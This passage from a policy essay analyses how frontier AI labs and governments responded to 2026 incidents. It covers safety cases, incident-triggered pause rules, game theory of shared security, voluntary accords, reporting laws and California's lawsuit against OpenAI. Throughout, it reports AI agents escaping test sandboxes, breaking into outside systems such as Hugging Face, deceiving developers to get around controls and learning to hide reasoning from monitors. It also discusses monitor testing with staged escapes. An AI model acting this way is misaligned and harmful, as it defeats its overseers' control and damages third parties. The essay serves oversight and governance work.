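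Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, welcomed the emphasis on openness but read the change as a sign that methods for assessing and reducing risk weren't keeping up with the models. He also worried that without firm thresholds, the danger could rise gradually with no single moment that set off an alarm.

Anthropic's argument is stronger against an indefinite halt, which could remove a careful company from the field, than against a pause of a few weeks. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments that summer, and by late September thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought Anthropic was in a strong position against OpenAI. Even short pauses have drawbacks, however. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI says its own pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and argues that a company holding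 back alone can lose ground. A promise to pause for a limited time after a defined kind of incident might keep much of the old pledge's value while avoiding most of Kaplan's objection.

### OpenAI's safety cases

A threshold policy allows work to continue until somebody finds a reason to stop, whereas under a safety case a company must first argue that its system is safe. Companies in industries where failures can kill people have long had to do this. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Anthropic had earlier sketched such arguments for a hypothetical model whose developers could not rule out that it was capable of causing a catastrophe.

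On 28 September 2026, eight days after the DNS escape, OpenAI extended the idea to training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that "structured safety documentation should be required before continuing" any frontier reinforcement learning run. A training team would therefore need a good argument for continuing, even if nothing had gone wrong.

The argument should cover how the company discourages bad behaviour in training, how it contains the model and how it monitors it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes some of the steps. Staff should clean up training tasks that reward cheating and keep tamper-proof records of what agents do. They should also use partly trained versions of the model to attack its sandbox. Automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, because a model rewarded for how its reasoning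 looks may learn to hide its intentions from the monitors.

The rules about people may be at least as important. According to a Chinese account, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone from another team must write a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument and independently assesses the risk. The training team must answer it. The case then goes to senior reviewers, including the head or a vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any of them can stop the run. This is a stronger check than the Preparedness Framework provides, since the Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations. A run should also pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.

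Incidents at other companies could trigger one of these rules. Under it, OpenAI should start a plan to pause every affected run if a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate a safety case. As 卜 describes the rule, OpenAI doesn't have to discover the problem itself. If another company had had this rule in July, OpenAI's naming of the package server would have been a reason to use it, provided that company ran the same server and its safety case relied on the server. A report that didn't name a flaw would be easier to dismiss.

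The guidelines are less demanding than they first seem. They cover reinforcement learning but not model release or use by staff. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new abilities make AI models harder to assess than aircraft or nuclear plants. The reviewers also work for the company that wants the model. thezvi doubted the guidelines would be enough but thought full adoption would leave the field far ahead of where it was.

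David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for twelve OpenAI launches, resigned soon afterwards. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, he blamed the company's culture more than any missing rule and said the rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. If he is right, a veto will do little unless reviewers feel able to use it. OpenAI did withhold GPT-6.1 Astra that month, which suggests that safety staff could sometimes win arguments about launches.

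By 18 November OpenAI had put at least some of its guidelines into practice. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company has introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. Two days earlier OpenAI had signed agreements with four outside assessors, whose work is meant to complement the safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine questions such as whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt to subvert its controls. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi thought the assessors were good choices but had less than the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised.

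The main policy has changed more slowly. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached Critical. In August 2026, The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that a rewrite was under way and that much of the existing document dated from 2023. OpenAI declared Astra Critical on 1 September, apparently under the old version, and does not seem to have published the new one by early December. Its practices are now stricter than its main written policy in several respects. That is better than practices that fall short of the policy, but OpenAI could relax them without breaking a published commitment.

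### Writing the response in advance

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos et al., 2025) proposes a way to make such policies more precise. A company first decides how much risk it will tolerate, such as the highest acceptable yearly chance of a certain amount of harm. It then chooses risk indicators, which are measurable signs of danger like a model's score on a hacking test, and control indicators, which measure the strength of its protections. Each rule takes the form "if this risk indicator passes X, these controls must reach Y", with Y high enough to keep the risk within the tolerance. If the company can't reach Y, it has to stop.

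Existing policies usually define dangerous capabilities better than they specify the safeguards those capabilities require. In April 2025, OpenAI defined Critical hacking ability in some detail, but it had not yet specified what safeguards would be good enough. Sixteen months later, it had to work them out while Astra was already in development. Under the approach of Campos and colleagues, OpenAI would have settled them before it started training the model.

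A company could write rules for outside incidents in the same form. In this sketch, the deadlines are illustrative.

| If another organisation reports | Then the company must | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A theft, break-in or escape, confirmed by the victim or with details that others can check | Search its own and its contractors' records for the same outcome, and apply cheap fixes | Start within two days |
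| The same, and the company runs a similar setup | Cut internet access for that kind of work until the search is complete | One day |
| The same, and the search finds a match or the logs are too poor to tell | Keep that work stopped until the monitors catch 20 out of 20 staged escapes | No fixed date |
| A new hacking ability, confirmed by an independent tester | Reassess which attackers its defences can stop | 30 days |

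The 20 staged escapes are a control indicator. If the monitors catch only 86% of escapes of that kind, they have about a 5% chance of catching 20 in a row (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05). Catching all 20 is therefore fairly strong evidence that the true rate is above 86%, but it provides little evidence about kinds of escape that the testers didn't think to stage.

These rules would have worked reasonably well in July 2026. OpenAI's announcement and Hugging Face's confirmation would have met the first condition on 21 July, and any organisation with a similar setup would have cut internet access by the next day. The UK AI Security Institute would have avoided its own incident a few days later, because that incident depended on open internet access. The false report about the Illinois water pump might have led other utilities to search their logs, since the water district itself had raised the alarm, but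 a search would have taken little effort.

The word "similar" is the weak point, because the people who decide whether two setups are similar may also be the people whose work would stop, and they can nearly always find a difference. Precautionary classification suggests treating the setups as similar unless someone can show, in writing and within the deadline, that the difference would have prevented the reported incident.

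## Should companies act alone or under shared rules?

Even a careful safety policy reflects the interests of the company that wrote it. Much of the harm from weak security falls on other people, as it did on Hugging Face in July, so a company that counts only its own losses will tend to spend too little on protection. Suppose there is a 17% chance of a break-in by a company's models that would do $200 million of damage, $180 million of it to outsiders. A $10 million rebuild that averted half the damage would prevent about $17 million of expected damage. Only $1.7 million of that would be the company's own, so under the break-even rule it would not pay for the rebuild.

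A company that stops work to improve its security may lose customers to a competitor that keeps working. A competitor's poor security can also harm the company, for example if criminals steal the competitor's model and use it to hack the company and others.

### A game between two companies

In *Interdependent Security*, Kunreuther and Heal (2003) studied organisations whose safety depends partly on each other's precautions. Their main example is an airline that screens its own passengers' bags but also carries bags from airlines that may not screen theirs.

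In the simplest version, two identical companies each decide whether to pay for protection without knowing what the other will do. An unprotected company has a probability p of suffering a loss L that starts within the company. Protection eliminates this risk. An unprotected rival can also pass on a loss, with probability q, even to a protected company. A second loss adds no further damage.

Suppose L is 1,000, p is 10%, q is 20% and protection costs 90. If the rival protects itself, protection is worth p × L, or 100, so the company should buy it. If the rival doesn't, the rival's failure would have caused the loss anyway in a fifth of cases. Protection is then worth only p × (1 − q) × L, or 80, which is less than it costs, so the company shouldn't buy it.

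| Expected cost to a company | Rival protects | Rival does not |
|---|---|---|
| Company protects | 90 | 290 |
| Company does not | 100 | 280 |

If both companies protect themselves, or if neither does, a company gains nothing by changing its choice alone. Both outcomes are therefore stable (game theorists call them Nash equilibria), although each company would pay 90 if both protect themselves and 280 if neither does.

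One company can break the deadlock by adding protection first. Its cost rises from 280 to 290 while it acts alone, but its rival can then cut its own cost from 100 to 90 by adding protection too. If the rival does, each company's cost is 90. The first company risks 10 to gain 190, so going first makes sense if it sees more than a 5% chance that the rival will follow. The rival has to know about the change, which is a reason to announce security improvements publicly.

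With more than two companies, one company or a small group can sometimes lead all the others to protect themselves, according to a National Academies appendix based on Heal and Kunreuther's later work. But a company has less incentive to start protecting itself when it has many unprotected rivals. In Kunreuther and Heal's version for computer networks, one infected machine can infect all the rest. If each unprotected rival has a 10% chance of passing on a loss, protection is worth 59 to a company with five such rivals and 12 to a company with twenty.

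The airline version is less discouraging because a bomb can destroy only one plane, however many airlines there are. An escaped agent that attacks one victim is like the bomb, but a stolen model is more like the virus because the thieves can use it against everybody.

### When going first is not enough

If protection costs 120 instead of 90, neither company will buy it, whatever the other does, even though both would be far better off protected, at 120 each instead of 280. This is a prisoner's dilemma. One company's good example won't change the other's choice, because the other gains by ignoring it. A fine of more than 40 for going unprotected would work, because it makes protection the cheaper choice whatever the rival does.

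Competition can create the same dilemma even when protection costs only 90. The game leaves out speed. Suppose a company wins business worth 30 by carrying on while its rival stops to improve security. Its cost of going unprotected then falls from 100 to 70, which is less than the cost of protection, so it no longer has a reason to follow its rival's example. Any advantage worth more than 10 would have this effect. Whether careful companies can lead by example therefore depends largely on how much business they lose by being careful.

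### Amodei's case for leading by example

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks a leading company can get others to adopt better safety practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls this a "Race to the Top". A company publishes its safety methods so that others can adopt them, and its good practices attract staff its competitors also want. Amodei says he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in that practice. He acknowledges that the approach works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

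Anthropic applied this idea in November 2026. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), it moved the start of its next model's main training from November to January to better protect the weights and improve the model's alignment. Dozens of technical staff had already moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others were to follow. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay, and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied by January.

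Anthropic's six-week delay of its next model is the clearest case of a frontier company giving up time for security without a recent incident of its own to address. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*).

It is harder to show that other companies follow such examples. In September, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and in November OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators. That looks like the Race to the Top, but OpenAI had by then also promised the White House independent assessments, and it announced the agreements just after California sued it. Anthropic's example, the promise or the lawsuit could each have been enough to prompt the agreements. OpenAI called for shared standards a few hours after Amodei announced the six-week delay,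 but it did not announce a matching delay.

Publishing what went wrong has worked better. Anthropic searched its own records because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and it lost no customers by doing so. In terms of the game, publishing helps most with precautions a rival would want anyway once it knew about the problem.

### Does restraint hand the lead to careless companies?

OpenAI points to the disadvantages of acting alone. It says that its September pause hurt it competitively, and that it has to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its promise to pause.

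AISI's estimate that the length of hacking tasks models can handle doubles every 4.7 months gives a rough idea of how far a company would fall behind by delaying alone. If one company made no progress for six weeks while its rival kept to that trend, the rival's model would end up handling tasks about 23% longer (2^(1.38 ÷ 4.7) ≈ 1.23). That gap is noticeable but hardly decisive, and delaying one training run doesn't stop all of a company's other progress. Repeating the delay with every new model would put the company much further behind.

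The argument also assumes that the company taking the lead is less careful. If two companies protect their models equally well, the public has little reason to care which is ahead. The argument makes more sense when a careful company holds back alone and a company without comparable safeguards overtakes it.

At the national level, the worry is about China. InfoCom reports that President Trump has argued for lighter rules because China might catch up, and has warned that strict regulation could slow American progress. Amodei shares part of this concern. He considers a general halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He proposes blocking sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cutting off its remote access to data centres, and protecting model weights better, so that American companies have time to be careful.

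Someone who cares mainly about staying ahead of China should support strong protection for model weights, even if they oppose slowing down. A company could lose its whole lead at once if its weights were stolen, whereas a pause gives up a little of it.

### What would binding rules require?

Amodei doesn't think that leading by example is enough, and wants Congress to pass binding rules. In his view, one company's retreat from its voluntary promises could be enough to endanger the public. He proposes five rules:

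- Companies assess the risks of training models and using them internally, as well as of releasing them.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models.
- Evaluators work inside the companies with employee-like access.
- A company waits 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to help build its successors.
- The government can block the training or use of a model whose abilities pass set limits without matching improvements in safety.

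The first of these addresses a gap that mattered in July, because the Hugging Face attack came from internal tests of an unreleased OpenAI model.

Anthropic plans to try a waiting period of only 14 days, less than a quarter of the shortest one Amodei wants the law to require. The game predicts this difference, because a company loses less by being cautious when its rivals must be equally cautious, though critics could still call it hypocrisy.

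Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further, with a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. The article also reports that some safety experts think Amodei's plan would not stop the most dangerous advances. These critics are concerned about the danger of superintelligence, but banning it would not by itself make companies seal the test environments they use today.

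### OpenAI's call for shared thresholds

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November and signed by Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposes that developers agree on capability thresholds and that each company show it has adequate safeguards before its models pass one. The first threshold would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the proposal to a 22 November essay by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wanted developers to agree on how to measure progress and what monitoring each threshold requires.

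This would help with the problem OpenAI describes, because a company that stopped to improve its monitoring would know that its rivals had to do the same before moving on. The thresholds apply whether or not anyone has reported an incident, so companies would also less often have to guess whether a rival's incident was relevant to them.

It is hard to measure when a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI favours perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, combined with other tests. Pachocki concedes that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much better at hacking without its perplexity changing much. OpenAI published its models' scores to help create a common yardstick, but outsiders can't check the scores because they come from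 the company's private code.

OpenAI also doesn't say how anyone would enforce the limits or what role governments might play. Without enforcement, shared thresholds could work if each company wants to be careful and only needs to know that the others will be too. They would probably fail if a company could gain more by secretly breaking the agreement than by keeping it.

### The White House Accord

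The US government has so far preferred promises to laws. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Basu summed up the government's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

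Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control in the Accord. A company monitors its models during training and use and ensures that they do not hack into other systems. An internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator checks them again, and a committee of independent board members receives the results and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

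A company that took these sensible steps seriously would be safer. But the Accord names no common auditor or standard way of testing, so two companies could claim to comply while doing very different amounts of work. It says the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards, which could fill this gap.

Kunreuther and Heal suggest how an industry group could pressure its members without a law. An airline association could require every member to screen bags, and members could refuse bags from airlines that don't. AI companies could similarly refuse to share threat information with a company that fails its audit, or agree to use only outside testers who meet a common standard. Neither measure would be as strong as a fine, but either would give companies more reason to be careful.

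### Could a quick rule fix the wrong practice in place?

A rule written in the weeks after an incident is likely to address the explanation people believe at the time. If Congress had passed a law in late July 2026, it might have required companies to secure the software servers that their test agents share. It would not have prevented OpenAI's September escape or addressed the reckless behaviour that Anthropic later recognised in its own models.

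OpenAI comes closest to accepting this objection in its November proposal, where it calls for standards that allow different technical approaches, with limits that developers can adjust as safety methods improve. This flexibility obviously appeals to a company that would have to follow the rules, but the events of the summer support the case for it.

This argument works better against detailed technical rules than against binding rules in general. A law can require a result and let companies decide how to achieve it. For example, it could require companies to detect staged escapes from their test environments within an hour, using any software they choose. Kunreuther and Heal describe a similar approach, in which firms make their own plans for meeting a standard and outside inspectors check them. The regulator would still need to revise the standard as models improve, but it wouldn't have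 to predict which server or setting will fail next.

### Sharing reports in private

Companies can share information directly without waiting for laws. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, exists partly for this purpose. In 2025 its members, which by then included Amazon and Meta, signed an agreement to share information about flaws, threats and worrying new capabilities. OpenAI lists the Forum among the bodies whose feedback it may use when assessing risks.

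A private channel can carry details that would be dangerous to publish, such as an unpatched flaw or the addresses of an attacker's computers. A company that receives them can check its own systems within hours. But outsiders can't see whether members share promptly, and companies outside the Forum may get nothing. AI executives were still publicly pressing OpenAI for details three days after it announced the Hugging Face break-in. The channel fell short, either because the Forum had not passed those details on or because the executives worked for companies it didn't reach.

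### What outside evaluators can see at OpenAI

Outside evaluators could make a company's reports more believable. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each of OpenAI's four evaluators will examine.

| Evaluator | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether selected models, some unreleased, could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice |
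| METR | Alignment and monitoring, in two separate assessments focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | What is missing from OpenAI's own tests of alignment after training |
| Goodfire | Models during training runs, to find faults and improve alignment |

Depending on the assessment, evaluators may see source code, training data, monitoring systems and partly trained models, and can talk to the staff responsible. They can learn much more than another company could from a blog post. A rival could, for instance, use METR's findings on monitoring to decide whether to copy OpenAI's monitors.

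As ITPro describes them, none of the four assignments mainly tests whether models can escape their sandboxes, even though models did so in July and September. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so it could add such a test later. Also, rivals will learn only what the evaluators publish. Goodfire will publish findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

### What the reporting laws tell rivals

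Laws already require some companies to report incidents, but mainly to governments.

| Rule | Deadline for the first report | Who receives it | Do rivals see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, a suitable authority such as the police | No, only an anonymised yearly summary |
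| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | State authorities | Not through the report itself |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Not through the report itself |

California's law, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, exempts incident reports from public records requests. Each year the Office of Emergency Services must publish a combined, anonymous summary of the incidents it has reviewed, leaving out anything that would endanger a company's trade secrets or cybersecurity. The California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* gives 1 January 2027 as the due date for the first summary. If a company reported an incident the following week,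 its rivals might wait almost a year to read about it, and even then they probably couldn't tell whether they ran a similar setup.

Voluntary disclosure worked much faster in July. OpenAI and Anthropic each announced their first break-ins within about a week of finding them, well inside California's 15-day limit, and rivals could read the announcements immediately. But that speed depended on the companies choosing to publish. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* notes that AI firms have often disclosed escapes weeks or months later, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

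SB 53 also covers fewer incidents than the term "critical safety incident" might suggest. Its definition mostly concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. It also includes some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. A quiet break-in at a small company's database could easily fall outside the definition.

Keeping the reports secret has some justification, because a company may say more to an office that won't publish its mistakes, and a public description of an unpatched flaw could help attackers. But it would be better if the office sent other developers a short technical warning within days. The warning would tell them what they need to know, which is what kind of test went wrong and what to search for, and would leave out the company's name, which they don't need.

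A deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident has another weakness. A company that never searches its records never discovers an incident, so the deadline never starts.

### California sues OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California became the first state to sue OpenAI over its models' cyberattacks. Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's unfair competition law. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that he wants financial penalties and a court order changing how the company works.

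Bonta describes the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 known "loss of control" incidents. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, his office says OpenAI admitted to at least 80 but would not answer detailed questions about them. The number shows that the July attack was not a one-off, but it doesn't show how serious the other cases were or how many tests they came from. No court has ruled on the allegations. OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed account, commissioned an independent one and told the organisations affected. It also said California was singling it out for a problem every major laboratory had found.

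Other authorities are also investigating. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports that 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI in early August to keep everything related to the intrusion. Alabama issued a subpoena later that month, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). An official at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency has opened a wider inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. Axios reported that this inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident.

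### Does liability discourage companies from searching?

In principle, liability should encourage companies to improve their security early. In Kunreuther and Heal's game, a company that has to pay for losses it passes on will buy protection at any price up to (p + q) × L, or 300 with the numbers above. It would therefore buy protection at 90, where the companies could otherwise both remain unprotected, and at 120, where neither would buy it voluntarily.

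California's suit could strengthen this incentive for OpenAI's rivals. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Bonta's office as calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" given how OpenAI tested its models. If that argument succeeds, a company that read about the attack and kept running similar tests would find it even harder to claim in court that it couldn't have foreseen a similar one.

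But liability can also make a company afraid to look for past break-ins. Suppose the penalty for a break-in would be the same whether the company reported it or outsiders discovered it, and outsiders would discover only 30% of unreported break-ins. A company that searched its records and reported what it found would pay every time, while one that didn't look would pay only 30% of the time. To remove that advantage, the penalty for an unreported break-in would have to be more than three times as high (1 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 3.3). The true discovery rate may be lower than 30%, since most of the victims of Anthropic's models apparently hadn't noticed the break-ins.

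The events of 2026 don't settle which effect is stronger. The threat of legal action didn't silence OpenAI. It kept disclosing incidents after the 15 attorneys general wrote to it, and in September it published a disclosure framework that promised to lean towards openness "even when significance is uncertain". The lawsuit might discourage disclosure more, because California has used OpenAI's own admissions against the company. But California also complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages, so saying less might not have kept the company out of court.

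Companies might also respond by keeping fewer records, since they can't hand over logs they have deleted. Then no one, including the company itself, could review past tests. A legal duty to keep test records for a year would prevent this at modest cost. A year would have been long enough to cover the January incident that Anthropic found in August.

Courts and regulators can make companies less afraid to look for incidents without letting them escape responsibility. They could impose lower penalties for incidents that a company finds and reports promptly, and higher ones for incidents it hides or never looks for. Victims should be able to claim compensation in either case. Amodei's proposal keeps companies liable even when they follow the new safety rules, which stops the rules from becoming an excuse to do the minimum. Lower penalties for honest reporting would be compatible with that, as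 long as they didn't also apply when a company failed to fix a problem its rivals had already made public.
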